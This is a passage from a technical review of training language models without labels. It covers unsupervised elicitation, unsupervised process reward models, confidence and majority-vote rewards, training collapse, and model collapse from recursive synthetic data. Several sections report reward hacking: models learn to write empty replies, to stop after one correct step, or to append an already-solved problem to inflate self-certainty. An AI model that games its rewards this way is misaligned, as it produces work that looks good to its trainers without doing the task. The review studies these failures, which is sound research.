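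The third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. None of the unsupervised methods managed this, and most scored the opinions about as confidently as the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues report in their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, which is a coherent way to label the data.

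They tried two remedies. One combined an unsupervised probe with a few easy, labelled examples, hoping these would steer it towards truth. The other combined many probes, weighted by how well they agreed with one another or by their accuracy on the easy examples, hoping that some had found the right concept. Both remedies helped sometimes, but neither worked reliably across the three challenges. Combinations of probes were the only methods that followed truth more than political leaning on LIAR, but they didn't solve the same problem on the news comments.

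Canavan and colleagues didn't run ICM itself, but there's little reason to expect that its search would have resisted these distractions. Labels sorted by political leaning are consistent and easy to predict from one another, and ICM selects only for those properties. Such failures would also be hard to notice outside a test, because people would use such a method where they have no true labels to show that a coherent set is wrong.

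### Labels for the steps of a solution

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, May 2026) extends the idea behind the same group's earlier joint-probability method from whole answers to single steps of reasoning. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, which helps with STaR's problem of right answers reached by bad reasoning. Training one normally requires people to mark the steps, or at least known final answers, but this method uses neither.

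The method looks for the first wrong step in a solution. For a three-step solution there are four possible verdicts: the first error is in step 1, 2 or 3, or there is none. If the verdict is step 3, a program writes a plus after each of the first two steps and a minus after the third, then adds up the log-probabilities a language model gives to those marks. It does this for about 13 solutions in one prompt, so the language model scores each verdict given the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the process reward model to give verdicts with a high joint score.

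The old problem came back in two forms. The score was very high when every solution was labeled as having its first error in step 1, and also when every solution was labeled as having no errors. A penalty now applies when these two labels together make up more than about three quarters of a batch.

Joint scoring improved results on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution. On all four sets of problems, the trained model beat the same language model judging one solution at a time. The score, which balances accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on GSM8K and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest set. The trained model still found the first error in only 34% of the flawed solutions in that set.

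It was as useful as supervised models for choosing the best of eight solutions, with an average accuracy of 60.1% against 60.0–60.8%. But the supervised models scored so similarly that this test may not be very sensitive. With a small Llama model and 256 attempts per problem, it beat taking the most common answer by up to 6.9 points, but the advantage was smaller for larger models.

The reinforcement learning results are more surprising. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 47.3% on three mathematics tests after training with the unsupervised rewards, compared with 43.2% when it was rewarded for correct final answers. Rewards from a process reward model trained on human step labels gave 45.8%, measured before training broke down. All the models trained with those human-label rewards eventually learned to write empty or nearly empty replies, which received high rewards.

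Gadetsky and colleagues traced the difference to the labels. When they trained another reward model in the ordinary way on the unsupervised model's labels, it did not reward empty replies. They haven't explained why these labels are safer.

The unsupervised rewards also had a loophole. After about 100 training steps, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began writing one correct opening step and then stopping. When asked for the sum of the values of *n* that satisfy |2*n* − 7| = 3, it replied that there were two cases to consider, listed them, and earned a reward of 0.99. Every step in that reply is correct, so a reward for correct steps can't distinguish it from a finished solution.

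## Rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers

ICM looks for labels that fit together across a whole dataset. A simpler method is to ask the model a question and reward it for being confident in its answer. This requires no reference answer, web page or consistency rule. But the loss is then measured on the model's own output, which the model can make more predictable without reasoning any better. Researchers tried many such rewards in 2025 and reported large gains, but longer runs have mostly ended badly.

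### Measures of confidence

Suppose the model answers a question $x$ with an output $y$ of $n$ tokens. The simplest *confidence reward* is the average log-probability of those tokens:

$$r_{\text{log-prob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Another reward takes the entropy $H_t$ of the model's prediction at each position:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} H_t$$

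The two are closely related because entropy is the model's expected loss. The second applies Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimization to every token of a written answer.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a third measure, *self-certainty*, in a method they call Intuitor. It measures how far each prediction is from an even spread over the whole vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

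$$r_{\text{certainty}} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V\,p_{t,j}\big)$$

Here $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. Two invented predictions over a vocabulary of four tokens show how this differs from entropy:

| Prediction | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.70 | 3.57 |

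The first prediction is much more confident when measured by entropy. Self-certainty ranks the second higher because it depends mostly on how little probability the model gives to the unlikely tokens. A model can therefore score well even when it splits its probability between two sensible next words, which may be why this reward harms the model more slowly than the others.

The fourth measure is a majority vote. The model answers the same question $N$ times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 otherwise:

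$$r_{\text{vote}}(y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer}(y) = \text{most common answer among } y_1, \dots, y_N\}$$

The formula doesn't use token probabilities, but an answer's share of the votes estimates the model's total probability of reaching that answer by any line of reasoning.

Voting was used to choose a model's answer before it was used for training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), taking the most common answer from 40 attempts raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model, from 43.0% to 69.2% in one test. Low agreement among the attempts was also a useful sign that the model was unsure. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) then fine-tuned a model on all the reasoning that led to the most common answer. This is roughly STaR with a vote in place of the reference answer.

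### Gains without answers

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 problems in MATH, with seven attempts per problem and no access to the answers. They compared self-certainty with a majority vote and with rewards for matching the true answer. The last two tests are of programming, which none of these models trained on:

| Reward | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | CRUXEval-O (%) |
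|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, using the vote as the reward worked as well as using the true answers. Self-certainty did slightly worse there but clearly better on code, where the model had started to reason in ordinary language before writing the program.

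After only ten updates, covering 1,280 problems, the self-certainty model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH, slightly above its final scores. It can hardly have learned much mathematics in that time, so it was probably making better use of what it already knew. The 1.5-billion-parameter model is a more extreme case. Its GSM8K score rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, and the first score was so low because the untrained model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

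Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied the vote to the test questions themselves. Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, takes an unlabelled set of questions, trains the model on votes over 64 attempts at each, and then measures accuracy on those same questions. AIME, like AMC, is a mathematics competition:

| | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
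| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 29.1 |
| with TTRL | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 23.3 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
| with TTRL | 10.0 | 32.3 | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 | 57.8 | 82.3 | 48.1 |
| with TTRL | 46.7 | 69.1 | 89.3 | 53.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math improved almost as much on MATH-500 as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the test's correct answers. Training on one mathematics benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so the model wasn't just settling on answers to particular questions.

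A model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than the original model's majority vote. He et al. measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B before this training at 50.8% with a vote over 1,024 attempts, while single answers from the trained model averaged 68.1%. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to TTRL's scores on AMC.) The votes come from the updated model at every step, so they can improve during training, and what the model learns on one question can help it with another.

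### When the vote is wrong

On AIME 2024, the vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. When the model's answers are scattered, most attempts match neither the true answer nor the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly get zero reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and argue that it explains how TTRL can work on questions the model mostly gets wrong.

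The argument is weaker than the 92% suggests. Suppose that of 50 attempts, 8 reach the same wrong answer, 1 is right, and 41 give other wrong answers. The vote rewards only the 8. The 41 other wrong answers correctly get no reward, so 82% of the rewards are correct. But the average reward is 0.16, so the update raises the probability of the popular wrong answer with a weight of 0.84 and lowers that of the right answer with a weight of 0.16. Only the nine incorrect rewards matter for choosing between those two answers, and all nine favor the wrong one.

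Much of the improvement on easy problems may have come simply from the model learning to state an answer and stop. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. If mathematical ability had been the main obstacle, the gap should have been much wider. The model also wrote an average of 2,339 tokens on the easiest problems, with a limit of 3,072. After training on them, it averaged 624 tokens and solved 71.2%.

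### Random rewards

The strongest reason for doubt is that random rewards, which contain no information, can improve a model's accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards in 2025, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

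This is puzzling because a random reward should have no effect on average. Because the reward doesn't depend on the output, the weight $r - \bar r$ is as likely to favor a bad answer as a good one, and the updates cancel. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a common rule that limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% either way, a token with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72 but can rise all the way to 1, because its upper limit is 1.08. A token with probability 0.01 must stay between 0.008 and 0.012. Random updates would then tend to favor whatever the model already did most often, which for this model included reasoning in the style of computer code.

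Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The third explanation is that the effect comes from the strength of the starting model. The argument for it is that clipping is too weak to account for the effect and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain.

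The prompt also affects the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) observes that leaving out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box can substantially shift these Qwen models' starting scores. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo-2 model random rewards for responding to strings of random tokens. The outcome differed greatly depending on whether the tokens came with instructions for solving a mathematics problem. So a prompt can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then happen to reinforce.

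TTRL's 36.7-point gain on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B is poor evidence that a model learns to reason from majority-vote rewards, since random rewards produced more than half that gain on the same model and test, though in a different set-up. The 15.1-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B is better evidence. So are Zhao and colleagues' controls, in which random rewards made training collapse while rewarding self-certainty improved the model.

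Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, ran a useful control of a different kind. As in *Tool-R0*, the model learned both to write problems of moderate difficulty and to solve them. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the solver's reward was a majority vote. In a second version, the solver's reward depended only on the format of its answer:

| Reward | Three-digit multiplication (%) | Linear equations (%) |
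|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.1 | 44.0 |
| Format only | 82.6 | 55.3 |
| Majority vote | 94.8 | 60.0 |

Format accounts for about 70% of the gain on equations but less than a quarter of the gain on multiplication. The vote can evidently produce gains beyond those from format when the model is already usually right.

### How the leading answer takes over

The effect of repeated voting follows from a standard result in reinforcement learning. Training often balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from a starting model $p$. For a new model $q$, the quantity to maximize is

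$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y) \log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $q$, define

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(q^*(y)/p(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ leaves

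$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)}$$

The last sum is the divergence of $q$ from $q^*$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the optimum.

With a majority vote, the reward is 1 for outputs that reach the leading answer and 0 for the rest. If the leading answer has a share $s$ of the probability, its share at the optimum is

$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{1/\beta}}{s\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - s}$$

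Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the leading answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Take $\beta = 1$ and a question on which the leading answer starts with 40% of the votes and a rival with 35%. If each round starts from the model that the last one produced:

| Round | Leading answer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The calculation is the same whichever answer is right. Accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the leading answer is correct, but falls from 35% to 4% if the rival is. He et al. call this shift of probability towards outputs the model already favoured *sharpening*, and argue that all confidence rewards of this kind produce some form of it.

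Real training moves towards the optimum in small steps. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on four problems, with 1,024 attempts per step. The leading answer never changed, and its share rose at each of the first ten steps. On one problem, its share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% over those steps and reached 99.8% by step 50.

If the penalty always measured change from the original model, the share in the table would stop at 0.64. But researchers normally use a far smaller $\beta$. At Intuitor's default of 0.005, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so the leading answer's share can get very close to 1 even with that fixed reference. This may be why a KL penalty of that size delayed collapse by only about 40 steps when He and colleagues tried it.

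### Training collapse

He et al. ran the most thorough test of these rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. One version used the majority vote and another used the true answers. Every test score is an average over 32 attempts at problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

Early in training, rewarding agreement with the vote worked as well as rewarding the true answers on all three tests, and sometimes better. After that, the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is called *training collapse*. The share of correct rewards fell too. It had been high because scattered wrong answers mostly differed from the vote and so correctly earned no reward, even when the vote was also wrong, as in TTRL's lucky hits. Once every attempt gives the same wrong answer, every reward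 is wrong.

They then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem. Updating on one example at a time, with rewards computed from an older version of the model, caused collapse within 20 steps. Training also collapsed sooner with more attempts. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but was stable for a full pass through the data with 8. More attempts make the majority answer more reliable, but also push the model towards it more strongly. Even with the most stable settings combined, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

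That is good evidence that a simple tuning mistake didn't cause the collapse, at least for this model. Another schedule might still work, and training can stop before 1,000 steps. But the reward keeps improving through the collapse, so it can't be used to decide when to stop without some true answers.

### Brevity, repetition and slow decline

He et al. compared five of these rewards, tuning each separately, and found that they failed in different ways. One used the probability of the whole output, which favours short answers because it is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer 0.00003. The model learned to write answers that were too short.

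The average log-probability and the entropy reward have the opposite weakness. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average loss of 0.5. If the model adds 100 tokens of repetition with a loss of 0.01 each, the average falls to 0.255 and the reward rises. Training with either reward ended in repetitive text.

Self-certainty and the majority vote declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within the first pass through the data. Padding a response doesn't change its vote, because only the final answer counts. Self-certainty was unusually little affected by the batch size and the number of attempts, though it improved the model less.

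A model can still learn to exploit self-certainty. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model score the answers. Around step 100, the model in training learned to add a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. This raised its self-certainty, but its answers grew much longer and its accuracy fell sharply. Training stayed stable when the current model scored the answers instead, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation. Longer runs by He and colleagues suggest that updating mainly postpones the problem.

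### One problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 100 passes over each and the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the most confident of the eight attempts tended to be correct.

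Even so, training on a wrong answer could improve answers to other problems. The researchers picked six problems on which the model's most confident attempt was usually wrong, and trained on each separately. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on the same two other problems. It had also done so in the first experiment, so those answers were probably easy to change. Still, the result fits the idea that confidence training changes general habits, such as how carefully the model follows its most likely line of reasoning, as well as particular answers.

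### Why small training sets stay stable

Training was more stable with fewer problems. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k, always for 600 steps of 32 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems didn't collapse, while runs with 512 or more did. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across three random seeds. Training on the 40 AMC problems themselves was also stable, and it improved scores on AIME 2024 as well. The stability of training on small sets helps to explain TTRL's success, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions.

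They next chose 32 problems on which the original model's vote was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. These gains can't have come from correct labels and, like the gains from random rewards, they suggest that a lot of the early benefit has little to do with whether the reward is correct.

He and colleagues think training on a small set of problems lets the model memorize a few answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and more than twice that with 512.

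The voting formula doesn't explain this difference. If the model learned to give its original leading answer to each problem, its accuracy would match that of the original majority vote, which is usually better than the original average. For accuracy to fall below its starting point, training on some problems has to change the model's answers to others.

### How collapse spreads between problems

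Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. All the problems share the network's parameters, and some changes to those parameters push every answer the same way, for instance towards short answers or a favourite number. Ding models $N$ problems with two possible answers each, "+" and "−". The model answers "+" to problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the log-odds $z_i$ of that answer change at the rate

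$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N} F_i + \eta \lambda^2 \bar F, \qquad F_i = p_i(1-p_i)(2p_i - 1)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence and $\bar F$ is the average of $F_i$ over all problems. This form of $F$ is for three votes per problem. The first term pushes each problem towards its own leading answer. The second pushes all of them together.

Suppose half the problems have $p = 0.6$ and half have $p = 0.4$. The values of $F$ are 0.048 and −0.048, so the shared push is zero. If a little random noise moves the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.42, the values become 0.057 and −0.039. Their average is positive, so the shared push moves every problem further towards "+". This feedback operates while the probabilities lie between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, a shared push dies away.

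So there is a race. Each problem has to become decided before the shared push overwhelms it, but its own term shrinks as $1/N$ while the shared one doesn't. The number of problems at which the shared push wins is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \log\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random imbalance, $F(a)$ is the pull at the starting level of confidence, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest possible pull. In Ding's simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% below this threshold, but above it every problem ended with the same answer, and accuracy fell to 50% while the vote reward reached 0.999. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.28 to 0.035 raised the threshold from 60 problems to 5,750.

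Ding also trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. When the network's design cancelled any push common to all inputs, training never collapsed. When Ding reintroduced a strong enough push of this kind, nearly every run collapsed. This supports the proposed cause quite directly, though in a tiny network.

The theory is much less reliable as a forecast. Predictions from the network's initial state were right about 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that the theory classed as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The theory also implies that more votes per problem should raise the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' finding that more votes make collapse happen sooner. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

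### Collapse as a test of a model

If collapse depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the time a model takes to collapse could be a useful measurement. He and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on majority votes and recorded when fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. They call this the Model Collapse Step, although "model collapse" usually refers to the decline of successive models trained on earlier models' output. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The test used 1.19 billion tokens instead of 6.66 billion and needed no true answers.

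How long a model lasted before collapsing predicted those gains better than another common test, which compares a model's success in one attempt with its success in 256 attempts. But the comparison covers only seven models. In the fastest version of the collapse test, three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups.

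Larger models weren't safer from collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable for longer than the 4-billion-parameter version, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama derivative lasted about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from TTRL, but their runs used small sets of questions, on which collapse is rare.

### Repairing the vote

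Most proposed remedies try to make the pseudo-label more reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards most of the information in the spread of answers, including correct minority answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. It also describes RESTRAIN, which gives softer weights to pseudo-labels and penalizes low-confidence responses, and SPINE, which updates only the tokens where more than one continuation is plausible.

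Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, weight each attempt's vote by the model's confidence while writing it. They measure the gap between the two highest probabilities at every token, and an attempt counts for more if this gap stays steady. They then multiply the reward by a credibility score, which is the highest confidence among attempts that gave the winning answer divided by the highest confidence among all attempts. If three attempts with a confidence of 0.7 choose one answer and two attempts with 0.9 and 0.95 choose another, the first answer wins by 2.1 to 1.85, but its reward falls from 1 to 0.7/0.95, or 0.74. A further reward favours decisive choices at uncertain points in the reasoning.

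Correct attempts tended to have larger and steadier gaps, and Xing and colleagues report consistent improvements over TTRL-style training. But every part of the reward comes from the model's own probabilities, so a confident wrong answer can score highest on all of them. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) noted that the field still lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels can be trusted.

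To counter the shared push, Ding adds a bonus for balanced answers across a batch, like the one that discouraged "always True" in label discovery. In the simple simulations, this prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the small Transformer, it stopped the network from giving every input the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned another rule that produced balanced answers but was unrelated to the task.

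### Checking an answer

Yang and colleagues observe in their survey that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds independent evidence by checking candidate answers with a tool before the vote. In its example, the check corrects a popular false answer that would otherwise gain a larger share each round.

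He and colleagues tried something between a vote and an outside check, training two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Finding a solution takes a search, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for example, the player has to find 3 × 7 + 5, which is then easy to confirm. After writing a solution, the model received a separate prompt to check the numbers and the total, and its verdict became the reward.

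Both models became more accurate than they did under the log-probability reward. Around step 200, the share of correct verdicts dropped as the model found wrong solutions that its own checking accepted. The share then recovered and stayed above one half, while the true success rate kept rising. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions rose from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

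He and colleagues count this as an external reward, which is a loose use of the term because the same model writes and judges the solution. Only the puzzle is external, since the model can't change its numbers or target. The model must also be able to carry out the check. The smaller base model learned with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another, while the instruction-trained version learned with both.

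## Retraining on generated text over many generations

Confidence rewards spoil a model within a single training run, but errors can also pass from one model to the next when the second trains on text the first wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this decline *model collapse*. The models first lose rare material, and later their output varies little and hardly resembles the original data. Unlike training collapse, model collapse can happen without a reward. Each model lowers its loss on the text it receives, and a perfect fit would reproduce the previous model's mistakes.

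### Wikipedia, generation after generation

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on these continuations, had it generate its own, and repeated the process over several generations. They tested every model on real Wikipedia text.

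When the later models trained on no original text, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28, an increase of roughly 0.34 in loss per token. In a second version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and perplexity rose only slightly. The models in that version made ten passes through their training data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

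The samples look worse than you would expect from the models' perplexities. After a passage about medieval church towers, the first model discussed Revival architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Repetition of this kind doesn't seem to cause the decline, because a penalty on repeated phrases made later models worse, doubling their perplexity compared with the original.

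Shumailov and colleagues also scored every generation's output with the model trained on real text. Over the generations, this first model assigned high probability to more and more of the output, but a growing tail consisted of text it would never have produced. So the later models produced a narrower range of text and also made new errors.

### How a rare word disappears

Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of the original text. The chance that a 1,000-word sample doesn't contain it is

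$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose a word has a frequency of one in 1,000, and each model learns word frequencies only from a sample of 1,000 words written by the previous model. If the word is missing from one sample, the next model will never write it, so no later sample can contain it either. In other samples the word appears two or three times and the next model overuses it, so on average its frequency doesn't change. A low frequency can recover by chance unless it reaches zero. The chance that the word has disappeared is about 53% after two samples, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this simple setting only one word eventually survives, and that each word's chance of being the survivor equals its original frequency.

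Larger samples make this much slower. A 10,000-word sample would miss the word about once in 22,000 tries. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) describe retraining as a random walk whose step length depends on the sample size. They prove that the sample must keep growing to prevent collapse, and must grow faster than linearly when the estimates are unbiased.

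Unlike a model that only copies word frequencies, a real network may give some probability to words missing from its latest training data, especially if it started from a pretrained model. It also adds errors that larger samples don't remove, because the network may be too simple to represent the data or training may not find the best fit.

Real text helps because it can restore words that have disappeared from the generated text. If each 1,000-word sample includes 100 words from the original text, a missing word has about a 10% chance of returning in each round.

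### Adding generated text instead of replacing

In most of the early experiments, each new dataset replaced the last one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that text on the web accumulates. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. The new stories either replaced the old data or joined it. These are the losses on held-out stories for a 9-million-parameter model:

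| | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Fourth model, data added | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| Fourth model, data replaced | 2.39 | 5.82 |
| Fourth model, replaced by a larger generated set | 2.18 | – |
| Tenth model, data replaced | 2.91 | 9.85 |

With accumulation, the loss fell slightly, perhaps because later models trained for more steps. The fourth row uses as much data as the second but no original stories, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the benefit of accumulation.

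A simpler case than theirs shows why accumulation works. Suppose each "model" is only an estimate of an average, and $m_{n-1}$ is the estimate after $n-1$ batches. The next batch comes from that model, so its average is $m_{n-1} + e_n$, where $e_n$ is sampling error. With replacement, this becomes the new estimate and the errors add up. With accumulation, the new estimate is the average over all $n$ batches. The first $n-1$ of them average $m_{n-1}$, so

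$$m_n = \frac{(n-1)\,m_{n-1} + (m_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = m_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

With accumulation, each new error counts for less. The expected squared error after $n$ rounds, as a multiple of the first model's, is $n$ with replacement and $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$ with accumulation. After 100 rounds these are 100 and 1.63, and the second never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same bound for linear regression. Replacing the data with a larger generated set each round gives 5.2 after 100 rounds, and the error keeps rising.

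The experiments are less conclusive than the algebra. The "real" text was TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in a small child's vocabulary, so the results are little evidence of what happens to rare material in human writing. With images of faces, the loss rose slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated pictures.

### How much real text is enough?

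*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in a regression setting, adding more training data can stop improving a model if even 1% of the data is synthetic. Larger models can make the problem worse, although extremely large ones may reduce it.

This is consistent with the bound, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether more data keeps reducing it. In the averaging example, accumulation holds the error at 1.64 times its starting value but never brings it below that value, whereas 100 batches of real data would cut it to a hundredth of that value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes a similar criticism, citing evidence that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

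Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted at least four meanings in the literature, including unlimited growth in error, convergence on a few kinds of output and the amplification of earlier models' quirks. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) addresses this confusion.

Researchers agree more about the extremes. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove, for a statistical model of language, that training only on synthetic data makes collapse unavoidable. They also estimate how much synthetic data a mixture can safely contain. *Preventing Model Collapse* (September 2026) still treated the amount of human data needed as an open question, and reported that small fixed shares of human data don't seem to be enough.

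### Keeping only the likeliest text

Filtering the generated text by the model's own perplexity removes rare material along with errors. For example, if a 20-token sentence has an average loss of 2.0, replacing one token of average loss with a word that has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and therefore a loss of 6.9, raises the sentence's average to about 2.25. The sentence is then more likely to fail the filter, regardless of its quality.

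If 25% of ordinary sentences pass the filter but only 5% of those with the rare word do, the word's frequency falls to about a fifth of its previous value every round, from 1 in 1,000 to roughly 1 in 3 million after five rounds. Generating more text makes it less likely that the word disappears by chance in sampling, but it doesn't prevent this decline, because the filter rejects sentences with the word more often than others in every round.

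The results at the two temperatures in the table above show something close to this. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.3, a word that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 2,150 times as likely. With replacement at this temperature, the tenth model's perplexity on the held-out stories was about 19,000, compared with 18 at a temperature of 1.0. Perplexity gets this high when a model gives almost no probability to words that appear in the original stories.

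Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable ones. This also favors likely text and may account for part of the decline they measured.

### Checks from outside the model

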